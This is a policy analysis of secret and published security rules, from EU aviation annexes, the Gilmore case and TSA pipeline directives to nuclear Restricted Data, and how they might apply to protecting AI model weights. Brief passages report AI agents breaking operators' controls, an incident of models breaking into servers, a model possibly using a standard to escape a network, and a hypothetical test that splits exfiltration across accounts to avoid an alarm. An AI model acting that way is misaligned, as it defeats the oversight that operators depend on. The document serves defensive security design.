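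The European Commission explains in the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 820/2008* (2008) that it had checked the secret measures against the three categories in the 2002 law and found that many "need not be kept secret". It moved the rest into a separate decision addressed to the member states. The form mattered because the treaty treated such decisions differently from regulations. Sharpston (2008), in *Gottfried Heinrich*, quotes the treaty as providing that such a decision took effect when the EU notified its addressees.

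The EU still uses this arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) is the public half of the current rules, and a decision numbered C(2015) 8005 is the unpublished half. The table combines examples from the 2008 and 2015 versions:

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin baggage | Prohibited articles, such as knives with blades over 6 cm | Technical specifications for screening equipment |
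| Vehicles entering the most sensitive areas | Staff must examine every vehicle, with the driver outside it | Further provisions on methods and exemptions |
| Airport staff | Permitted screening methods, such as hand searches and metal detectors | Further provisions on screening and exemptions |

This division separates rules that people must obey from thresholds for catching those who don't. A passenger has to know about the 6 cm limit to pack a suitcase. Passengers don't need to know the smallest amount of explosive that a scanner must detect, and a bomber who knew that amount could bring less.

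The public text also names the secret decision wherever it applies, so an airport manager reading the section on vehicles can see that more rules exist and ask the national authority for them. Poland's aviation authority publicly invites airlines to apply for an exemption under point 6.8.2 of the secret decision (ULC's *Exemption form the requirements of point 6.8 of the Annex*). An outsider learns that the exemption exists but not what an airline must show to get it.

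The 2008 list only partly settled Heinrich's question. It named cricket bats, golf clubs, lacrosse sticks, canoe paddles and fishing rods, but not tennis rackets. It also prohibited "any blunt instrument capable of causing injury", which a strict guard could still apply to a racket. Authorities could ban further articles, but had to make reasonable efforts to tell passengers before they finished checking in their hold baggage. Passengers warned by then can put their rackets in the hold, so they don't risk having to choose between the rackets and the flight at the checkpoint.

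The position of airlines and airports is less clear. *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) states in its preamble that the Commission should generally publish measures that directly affect passengers and give sensitive ones only to operators with a legitimate interest. But the Heinrich judgment refers to "natural and legal persons", which include airlines. The court left open whether there could be exceptions to the duty to publish regulations. The case did not require it to decide whether a state may bind an airline by giving it a confidential text, though the EU acts on the assumption that a state may do so.

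### Gilmore and the identification rule

A US court had faced a similar question three years earlier and ruled against the passenger. On 4 July 2002, John Gilmore, a Californian, tried to fly from Oakland to Baltimore without showing identification. According to *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (Paez, 2006), the opinion of a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel, an airline ticket clerk thought the identification rule was a federal aviation requirement, another employee called it a government law, and a supervisor said it was the airline's own policy.

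Gilmore tried another airline at San Francisco the same day. The ticketing agent told him he could not get around the rule. A security manager then said he could fly without identification if he accepted a more thorough search, but Gilmore refused to let staff search his bag by hand. Another security employee told him the rule was in government directives that the employee was not allowed to disclose. These directives changed as often as weekly, differed between airports and reached the airlines orally.

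Gilmore sued, arguing that the government had penalised him under a law he had never seen. Government lawyers at first refused to confirm or deny that the identification policy existed. In May 2004 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for airport security, publicly confirmed that it required airlines to ask passengers for identification.

After hearing the appeal, the judges ordered the government to file the relevant material under seal. *Legal Documents*, the case archive on the campaign site Papers, Please, records that Gilmore asked to see the material. Four days later, the court amended its order so that only the judges could see it.

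Gilmore lost his claim about the secret law for three main reasons. The rule carried no criminal penalty, so the court distinguished it from a California loitering law that the Supreme Court had struck down as too vague. Gilmore also had actual notice, because staff had told him his two options and he had seen a sign about identification. The judges had also read the directive and found that it gave airline staff clear standards and applied to every passenger. They rejected his other constitutional claims too, partly because he could have left the airport and travelled another way.

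The second reason is persuasive on these facts but would not extend far beyond them. The rule "show identification or accept a search" can be explained in one sentence, but a sign reading "no prohibited articles" would not tell a passenger whether to pack a racket. Even in Gilmore's case, the short versions were unreliable. The sign said that passengers "must" present identification, and the first agent at San Francisco agreed, so a traveller who trusted either would not have known that the directive allowed a search instead.

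The third reason depends entirely on the judges' reading. Sealed review is a real check, and it gave Gilmore more protection than if the court had taken the government's word. But he could not point out an ambiguity in the text or argue that the airline had misapplied it. A brief to the Supreme Court, posted by Papers, Please (2006), argued that even a clear standard was unknown to the people charged with enforcing it. The employees' conflicting answers lend that some support, although all of them knew to ask for identification. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2006) urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the court declined to hear it in January 2007.

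Heinrich was also told at the checkpoint what he could not carry. The Ninth Circuit might have counted that as notice, but the European court required publication. The courts applied different law, since the EU treaty expressly required regulations to be published and Gilmore relied on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.

### When an unpublished US rule can still bind someone

US law has its own publication requirement, which the Gilmore opinion did not discuss. Section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Freedom of Information Act, requires agencies to publish their generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An agency may not use an unpublished rule against anyone except a person who has "actual and timely notice of the terms thereof".

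Each part of that exception matters. Suppose an agency requires a company to change its passwords by Friday but does not publish the rule. If the agency sends the full text on Monday, the company has actual and timely notice of the terms. If the agency sends the text the following week, the notice comes too late. If it sends only a message that "new password rules apply", the company knows that a rule exists but not what it requires.

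The government may not always need this exception. The same section does not apply to matters that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure, so an agency could argue that it never had to publish a restricted directive. The agency would still have to give fair notice, as the Constitution requires. In practice, the simplest way to satisfy both the exception and the fair notice requirement is to give the text to everyone who must follow it.

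### Sensitive Security Information

The directive in Gilmore's case was Sensitive Security Information, which is controlled but not classified, like the Safeguards Information used for nuclear plants. By law, this category covers information obtained or developed for transport security if the TSA decides that disclosing it would be "detrimental to the security of transportation". The rules for handling it are in part 1520 of title 49 of the federal regulations.

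Part 1520 restricts whole types of document. As Paez notes, these include "[a]ny Security Directive or order" that the TSA issues, as well as operators' security programmes. A directive is therefore restricted, even if most of it is harmless, unless the TSA decides to release it. The nuclear law is stricter with the regulator because it ties secrecy to the harm that specific details could cause. The EU's secret annex had the same weakness as the US category, since it kept a list meant for passengers as secret as a scanner's specification.

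An operator may share the information with people who need it for their work, such as the engineers who carry out a directive or the lawyers who advise on it. Recipients do not need a government clearance, though the TSA can require a background check. They must keep the information secure and refer outsiders' requests for it to the government. Anyone covered by the rules who discloses it without permission can face a civil penalty.

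An airline that objects to a directive can send the TSA written comments, but this does not postpone the deadline. If it cannot carry out a measure, it must propose an alternative for the agency to approve. It can also ask a federal appeals court to review the directive, and it starts in a much better position than Gilmore because it has the text. However, if the TSA accuses the airline of a violation, the agency may decide whether to release further restricted information for the airline's defence.

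The law also lets the TSA issue directives without first giving notice or inviting comment. Skipping these steps makes sense when officials learn of a plot and want airlines to act the next day, but less so when a measure will take a company months to install, as pipeline operators found in 2021.

### The pipeline directives of 2021 and 2022

Colonial Pipeline carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked the company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. They reached its business computers through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and some filling stations ran out of fuel.

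The TSA had been responsible for pipeline security for almost 20 years but had relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks it issued a first directive, which required the most important operators to report cyber incidents to the government and name a security coordinator. A second followed in July 2021. The agency announced that operators would have to take specific measures against ransomware, prepare a recovery plan and review the design of their networks, but it restricted the directive's text as Sensitive Security Information.

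The operators therefore had notice of their duties, but they complained that the duties were too prescriptive and the deadlines too short. Many of the measures suited office computers better than the machines that control valves and pumps. A company can restart an office computer overnight to install an update, but restarting a pipeline's control system may interrupt the flow of fuel. An operator could ask the TSA to accept an alternative, but it could not discuss the exact wording of the measures with outside engineers who had no need to know it. If the TSA had let independent experts read the measures, they could have spotted any that did not suit pipelines.

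In July 2022 the TSA replaced the directive with a public version that sets outcomes and lets each operator choose how to achieve them. For example, an operator must separate its networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if someone breaks into the business computers. This requirement addresses the problem at Colonial without revealing to attackers how any company has arranged its network.

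Each operator had to submit a plan to the TSA describing its measures and timetable. Once the agency approved the plan, the operator had to follow it. The plans are restricted, much as the approved site plans of chemical plants were.

In 2021 the public could learn from the TSA's announcement that operators had to review their network design, but not what the review had to include. The published 2022 text requires a review at least every two years and specifies that it must examine network traffic and system logs for weaknesses. Outside engineers can now argue that two years is too long. Attackers gain little from the text, because it doesn't reveal when a company's next review will take place or what the last one found.

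Software updates show the change from fixed measures to plans. A hypothetical prescriptive rule might give every operator 30 days to install an important update. Under the 2022 directive, the operator instead sets a timetable based on how serious the flaw is. If it cannot install an update without disrupting the pipeline, it must explain how it will reduce the risk in the meantime. This approach suits pipelines better, but like other outcome-based standards, it relies on the judgment of the regulator, in this case the TSA.

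Secrecy did not necessarily cause the trouble with the first version, since the unsuitable measures would have been just as hard to install if the list had been published. But publication made it easier to find faults in the text. The change to requiring outcomes also removed much of the reason for withholding the text, because the sensitive details moved into the plans.

Directives are also meant to be temporary. The TSA has repeatedly renewed the pipeline directives, which can last beyond 90 days only if a government board ratifies them. In November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule that would keep the approach of published outcomes and approved plans and extend it to railways. Anyone could comment on the proposal, including people the TSA would not have allowed to read the July 2021 directive.

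### Whom a withheld rule can bind

A regulator can fairly bind a pipeline company to rules that the public may not read, because it can send the company the text and ask it to confirm receipt. The TSA's pipeline directives covered roughly a hundred operators, and the agency had notified each one individually. A company that has the text can object to a measure, propose another or go to court. Participants in the unpublished US framework for AI models reportedly had to remember what they were told in a briefing, which is a poor substitute for a written text.

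Showing secret rules only to the people who must follow them cannot work for airline passengers. The regulator would have to give the text to millions of people, including anyone who bought a ticket to plan an attack, so it would no longer be secret. The regulator can still hide how it checks passengers, but it has to tell them what to do. The Ninth Circuit accepted a spoken instruction and a sign as notice, which may be enough for a simple request. Publishing the rules is fairer to passengers. It is also safer for the regulator, because after the European court's ruling, Austria could not enforce any ban on rackets that existed only in the secret annex.

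Contractors fall between these two groups. If a pipeline operator hires a firm to maintain its control system, the regulator may not know the firm exists. Before the firm's technicians start work, the operator has to pass on the parts of the directive they must follow. If it does not, the regulator can still penalise the operator for a missed measure but would struggle to show that the contractor knew the terms.

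## Nuclear weapons design: information restricted from its creation

The TSA could restrict its pipeline directives because it had written them. US law goes much further for nuclear weapons, restricting information about how to design a bomb even if a private citizen works it out from library books. Some writers on AI have looked to this power as a model for controlling AI research, although the courts have hardly tested it.

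### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act classes nuclear weapons design information as Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists three subjects the term covers: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition does not mention who produced the information or where it came from, so the government treats any idea that fits it as restricted from the moment someone has it, a doctrine known as "born secret".

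Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information is open until an official acts to make it secret, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton essay. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. If a Pentagon engineer and a hobbyist independently invented the same way to hide a submarine, officials could classify the engineer's report but not the hobbyist's notes. If they had invented the same warhead instead, the Atomic Energy Act would cover both the report and the notes.

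Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, Restricted Data stays restricted until officials decide that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The law directs them to review the data continuously and to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information. Without such releases, the restrictions on information about using special nuclear material to produce energy would cover much of what an engineer needs to know to run a civilian power plant.

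Having the information is not by itself a crime. A person who shares it commits a crime only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have "reason to believe" that the information will be used that way. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to share it.

The Act gives outsiders poor notice of what is restricted. People in the nuclear programme have classification guides, but a private citizen may have to ask the government, as a magazine did in 1979.

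### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article in The Progressive magazine. In February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

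Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Some of the facts had already appeared in public sources, but he found that none of those sources correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He also counted Morland's skill in selecting and combining the facts as part of the danger.

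Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because the papers described old events, and partly because a specific statute covered information about the bomb. He also reasoned that an unjustified ban would seriously harm press freedom, while mistakenly refusing one "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This argument depends much more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on how likely it is. A government could use it against almost any publication it linked to a terrible enough disaster, including a paper on AI.

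Before issuing the injunction, Warren proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer or retired judge receive clearances and try to settle the disputed deletions. He would issue the injunction if either side refused, and he issued it that day. The panel would have given the magazine a review by people outside the department that had declared its article secret.

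The defendants soon argued that the information was already public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), they said the government had declassified parts of two weapons reports and inadvertently left the full reports in an open library at Los Alamos for several years. Warren's *Memorandum and Order* records that he heard this argument in closed session on 12 June. The injunction stayed in place.

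In September another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen that disclosed the key principles. The government gave up its attempt to stop The Progressive the next day, according to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. Energy Department officials seemed more interested in finding the leaker than in prosecuting the newspaper. *The H Bomb Case* reports that the censorship lasted six months and nineteen days. The magazine published the article that November (Parker 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

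After the government dropped the case, the higher courts had nothing left to decide. The entire opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is the word "dismissed". The constitutional support for restricting privately derived information therefore consists largely of one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts, although the law itself remains in force.

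### A narrower power over inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication of a patent application on national security grounds. It can cover a private invention developed without secret sources, but the process begins when the inventor applies for a patent.

| Power | What it covers | When secrecy begins | Does it reach purely private work? |
|---|---|---|---|
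| Ordinary classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | When an official classifies it | No |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | When someone creates it | Yes, in the government's view |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | When the government issues an order | Yes, if the inventor applies for a patent |

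The third power would apply to little AI research. A developer that keeps a training method as a trade secret never sends it to the patent office, and a researcher who posts a paper online publishes the method before any patent examiner sees it.

### Constitutional limits on classifying AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, ask whether US courts would accept the licensing of AI model releases and the classification of AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Mark and Scher support both policies, which makes their doubts about classification more persuasive.

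A licensing scheme is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In the paper's view, the amendment's protection of free speech probably does not cover model weights, because they instruct a machine and do not express ideas between people, though it probably does cover the algorithms that researchers write and discuss. Even if a court treated a licence as a restriction on speech, the scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and required the government to justify each refusal.

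Classifying research would stop people from publishing their own ideas, and courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher point out that in 1979 the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They wrote before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. That incident makes the risk look less speculative, but it would not prove that publishing a particular training method would cause immediate harm.

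The government would also need a new law to classify privately produced AI research. Mark and Scher find that no agency now has this authority, and they expect courts to require a clear grant of power from Congress. Even with such a law, prosecuting a leak can reveal more secrets in a public trial. Partly for this reason, officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline.

### Could a model's answers be Restricted Data?

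Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already apply to AI. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources as Morland did. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can filter such answers. But if it releases the weights, anyone may be able to extract the information, so the weights might count as restricted.

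The essay rates the chance of liability as high, which seems too confident given how little case law there is. The Progressive's editor had told the department that the article contained weapons design information, whereas a developer may not know whether its model can produce such information. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could help show that it had "reason to believe" its model might cause harm. If courts agreed, developers would have a reason to stop publishing such warnings.

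Testing the model is also awkward, because the tester has to know the restricted answer to recognise a correct bomb design. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to evaluate their models. They accept that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies, but smaller ones would need a formal process. The government could run the test with cleared staff and tell the developer which kinds of answer to block, without revealing the correct design.

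### Review before publication

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing research forbidden by a hypothetical international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. One is to make high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to inspectors before publication. The inspectors, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers, would check that the work was not forbidden. Researchers might also have to register their plans in advance.

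Scher deliberately leaves open which research the agreement would forbid. That is reasonable for a paper on verification, but a law would have to specify it. "Design of atomic weapons" is a fairly definite subject, but a method that makes it cheaper to train a medical model may do the same for a hacking model. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether to release such a method. Researchers would also struggle to know whether they were allowed to discuss an idea with colleagues before the review.

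Review also works only on people who submit their papers. To find secret projects, Scher relies more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Why AI methods are harder to contain

"One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", Warren wrote. A country with access to Morland's article would still have needed a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. Mark and Scher observe that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having them. Secrecy may have helped limit their spread, but the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain much of it.

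AI researchers often need only a few chips to discover a new method. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers usually need far more chips to find out whether a method will improve a frontier model. Chip controls can therefore limit who tests and uses a method at full scale much better than who discovers it.

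The methods also spread easily, because researchers describe them in papers, put them into shared software and remember them when they change jobs.

Keeping even one result secret can matter a great deal. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, agreed to withhold some of their results before the United States had any law on atomic secrets. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Szilard, however, had to persuade a small community in wartime, while Scher roughly estimates that frontier AI has tens of thousands of relevant researchers, many of whom work for competing companies.

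Those companies already keep many of their methods secret. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that developers increasingly leave their insights unpublished for commercial reasons, but add that governments may need to restrict publication of the most dangerous ones. A government could start by requiring developers to guard these methods better. That wouldn't stop an academic from discovering and publishing the same method, but it would avoid most of the constitutional problem.

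### Restricting a regulator's own thresholds

A regulator writes its own tests, so it needs much less legal power to keep them secret than an AI version of the Restricted Data rules would require. It can classify its hacking tasks, for example, or put them in a controlled category, and make confidentiality a condition of seeing them. It has no need to stop a university researcher who has never seen the tasks from publishing her own hacking test. Under an AI version of the Restricted Data rules, she might have to withhold her test because of its subject.

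The weaker power might not prevent publication. If a newspaper obtained the regulator's tasks, a court might well refuse to stop it from printing them, as the Supreme Court did with the Pentagon Papers. But the regulator could then write new tasks and retest the models, whereas the government could not change the physics of the hydrogen bomb after the Press Connection printed Hansen's letter.

A developer's security plan falls between these cases, because the developer writes it and the government may only receive a copy. To bind outsiders who obtain the plan, Congress would probably need to create a category like Safeguards Information, which covers the defences of nuclear plants. Such a law could cover only the defences of particular companies, so that researchers could still publish general methods for training or securing a model.

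## What carries over to AI, and a requirement written in layers

A law against the theft of model weights could borrow from most of the older rules, but none of them is a complete template.

| Case | Public | Withheld, and from whom | Who checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft SL5 standard | The controls and many figures | Each developer's own settings, from outsiders | Largely the developer | It binds nobody |
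| State AI laws | Developers' frameworks | Redacted passages, from the public and usually the state | In Illinois, an outside auditor from 2028 | Many frameworks were too vague to violate |
| EU Code of Practice | The code and some summaries | Frameworks and reports, from the public | The AI Office | Too early to tell |
| Federal review of AI models | The executive order | The test, threshold and terms, from the public and many developers | The NSA | Participants reportedly relied on memory |
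| Nuclear plants | A general description of the attackers | Their number and exact weapons, from anyone without a need to know | The NRC, partly through mock attacks | Industry appeared to influence the threat |
| Chemical plants | 18 objectives | Site plans and tiers, from all but authorised users | DHS inspectors | Guidance went out of date, then the law lapsed |
| Electricity grid | The standards | Critical sites and most violators' names, from the public | NERC and FERC | Customers cannot see who broke the rules |
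| Aviation (EU) | What passengers may not carry, since 2008 | Equipment specifications, from passengers | National authorities | A court refused to enforce an unpublished annex |
| Pipelines | Required outcomes, since 2022 | Operators' plans, from the public | The TSA | The earlier, restricted text suited pipelines badly |
| Nuclear weapons design | The subjects the law covers | Design details, from almost everyone | The Energy Department | A newspaper printed the key principles |

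The nuclear, chemical and pipeline regulators ended up with much the same system. They published what a firm had to achieve, approved its confidential plan and checked whether the firm followed it. AI rules so far include only parts of this system. California has public duties and company frameworks, but no official approves the frameworks. In the federal review, officials make decisions without a published procedure.

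Very few of the problems in the last column came from an attacker reading a published rule. More often, regulators let guidance go out of date, checked too little, or hid a text from people who needed it. This is some evidence for publishing more, though attackers rarely explain how they prepared, and a regulator that learned how might not tell anyone.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

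Several of these industries also appear in the 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues, which looks for ways to get AI developers to adopt stronger security. The text refers to seven case studies, but one table lists eight. The extra one is probably FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, because a second table omits it. The others are the nuclear, chemical, electricity and payment card regimes, two regimes for government contractors, and HIPAA, the US law protecting health records.

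The researchers also conducted 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration, and relatively few interviewees worked at AI laboratories at the time. The study is therefore stronger on how the older regimes work than on what developers would accept.

Some of the best evidence from HIPAA concerns inspection. The health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, with many organisations lacking basic safeguards for electronic records. Yet its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. A regulator with ten AI developers to inspect could visit them all, which the health department could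 never do with the more than a million organisations HIPAA covers.

Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI and a fourth, voluntary option:

| Option | Which developers | Who checks | Main pressure | Study's security rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Those above computing thresholds | Government inspectors and test teams | Fines, suspended operations, publicity | High |
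| Authorisation for federal use | Those supplying federal agencies | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join a consortium | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of certification, publicity | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Those that want help | No compulsory check | Market forces | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The researchers acknowledge that they had too little public data on firms' security to say firmly which approach works best. Secrecy is probably one reason the data is limited. For example, a researcher who cannot see which electricity companies broke the rules cannot easily test whether fines made those companies safer. A regulator that wants to know whether its rule works should therefore publish at least some results from the start.

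The study's first option is not careful enough about publication. It would let the regulator name a developer that failed to comply, describe the violation, and say what the developer had or had not done about it. If the regulator announced that a company had ignored three warnings about unmonitored administrator accounts, it would embarrass the company but also show thieves which accounts to attack.

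The study compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with the main public standards and found that some had no detailed standard. These included decoy systems to catch intruders, limits on outgoing data, and the practice of designating which details of a security system are sensitive. The study does not define detailed security controls itself.

A drafter can keep the secret part short because others have since published much of the ordinary security advice. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, which RAND thinks developers can introduce in stages over six to 12 months. NIST has drafted guidance on securing AI data centres and invited public comments until 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that NIST's security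 publications have often become part of contracts and regulators' expectations.

### Where AI differs from the older industries

Frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator could discuss each company's plan in detail. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that international rules can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He adds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

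The small number also makes anonymity harder. If a chemical regulator announced that one of 3,200 plants had failed an inspection, an attacker would learn almost nothing, but if an AI regulator said the same of one of seven developers, the attacker would have only seven to consider. Private lobbying is easier too, because seven chief executives can coordinate their objections in one telephone call. Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous computing power. If better methods let 50 companies reach the frontier, the regulator would have to share its restricted text much more widely.

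The second difference is that nobody may notice a theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and want governments to keep the weights of the most advanced systems from rogue actors. The comparison fits the possible harm better than the theft, because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, while a copied file is still there. A thief can also make more copies, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

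This strengthens the case for hiding what triggers an alarm, since the alarm may be the only sign of a theft. But it also strengthens the case for publishing inspection results. People living near a badly run chemical plant may eventually notice a leak or an explosion, but nobody outside a developer would notice that its weights had been stolen. Without published results, the public could have no evidence about a developer's security for years.

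Attack methods also change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners restricted access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in their own software. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. An attacker with a similar model could run the same kind of search.

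Secrecy about barriers is worth less if attackers can find the weak points themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on computer security to argue that hiding flaws will not work for AI, and that coordinated disclosure can make systems safer. Coordinated disclosure generally means repairing a flaw before publishing it. Fast-changing attacks therefore favour publishing most strength requirements and keeping test scenarios secret only while they are useful.

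The shortage of inspectors is another reason for openness. According to Mitch and colleagues, the government's test teams struggle to recruit and keep staff, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. Before that, CISA had spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Testing each of seven developers for that long every year would take 56 team-months, or almost five teams working year-round. Commercial tests typically last two or three months.

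Security clearances would reduce the supply further. They require US citizenship, while many AI researchers were born abroad, and the agency that handles clearances has a large backlog. Both problems are additional reasons to prefer controlled information to classified information.

Finally, AI systems may read the standard themselves. A published standard will probably end up in the training data for new models, and a model working inside a developer's network might use it to look for a way out. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, without instruction, take significant actions that break their operators' controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies told developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. The agencies were also particularly concerned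 about the copying of model weights.

Detection thresholds would help an AI agent more than strength thresholds would, as with a human thief, so the alarm settings again need the most protection. The older rules for controlled information require vetting for people but not for software, and an engineer with a valid need to know could paste a restricted page into an AI assistant for a summary. An AI version of those rules would have to keep restricted text off any system that AI agents can read, except approved ones.

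### One requirement in four layers

The requirement below applies these choices. All of its numbers and dates are invented. It assumes a criminal attacker, corresponding roughly to RAND's SL3, because commercial testers can imitate criminals and RAND has already published suitable controls.

| Layer | Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public duty | By 1 January 2028, a large developer must be able to stop an organised criminal group, helped by one employee, from copying its weights. Copying them over the network must take at least 180 days, and the developer must detect an attempt early. If it leaves a serious fault unrepaired for 30 days, it pays $10 million, plus $1 million a day. | Everyone |
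| Restricted annex | The test team has 12 people, $4 million, 20 weeks and one engineer's login. An alarm must sound before 2 gigabytes leave without approval, and staff must cut the connection within 30 minutes of an alarm. A sealed part contains the test scenarios. | The developer's engineers and lawyers, inspectors and vetted reviewers. The developer sees the scenarios only after the test. |
| Developer's plan | Hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second. Software sounds an alarm when any account sends 500 megabytes without approval. Two security engineers are always on duty. | The developer, inspectors and vetted reviewers |
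| Public result | The developer's name, pass or fail, the type of each serious finding, and the number of days it took to repair. | Everyone, after the repair or after 30 days |

As in the nuclear rules, the public duty describes the attackers but not their number. The minimum copying time is a strength threshold, so it can be public, while the alarm limit belongs in the annex. Under the hardware limit in the plan, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days. This is about five days more than the minimum, so the developer complies.

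One real developer has publicly promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for quantitative security thresholds. Apart from the 180 days, the public duty above would also look fairly vague to a grader. The difference is that its other numbers are in the annex, which both the developer and the inspector have read.

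The penalty also needs checking against the size of the company. In Mitch and colleagues' illustration, the fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, but the total is capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the cap is $10 million, so the opening fine alone would reach the cap and the daily fine would add nothing. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would face 78 days of daily fines before reaching the cap. A drafter who wants a cap could also set the opening fine as a share of revenue, so that the daily fine still puts pressure on a smaller company.

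A requirement to defend against state attackers could be written in the same four layers. The controls that Thiergart and colleagues propose for SL5 could make up much of the public duty. The annex would probably need a classified supplement, and government agencies would have to do the testing.

### A failed inspection and an appeal

Suppose the regulator has approved the plan and sends in a test team. The testers place a dummy file among the real weights so they can try to steal it without putting the model at risk. Using the engineer's login, they find a flaw that gives them an administrator's powers and create 75 accounts. Each account sends out 400 megabytes of the dummy file. Over three days, 30 gigabytes leave the network, 15 times the limit in the annex, but no alarm sounds because no single account has reached 500 megabytes.

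The testers then set off an alarm to time the response. The inspectors record that the staff took 45 minutes to cut the connection.

The regulator sends the developer a written result with two serious findings, one for late detection and one for slow response. It attaches the test log and unseals the scenario. The 30 days for repairs start at once. An appeal suspends the fine, but the developer must still make the repairs while the appeal is pending. Chemical companies normally did not have to carry out an order while they contested it, but here a delay would leave the weights exposed.

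On day 5, the developer appeals to a panel of three vetted people who do not work for the regulator, arguing that its response took only 25 minutes. The log shows that the testers began sending data at 14:00, the alarm sounded at 14:20, and the staff cut the connection at 14:45. Under the annex, the response time starts at the alarm, but the inspectors had counted from the start of the transfer. The panel withdraws this finding. The developer could prove the mistake because it had both the annex and the log.

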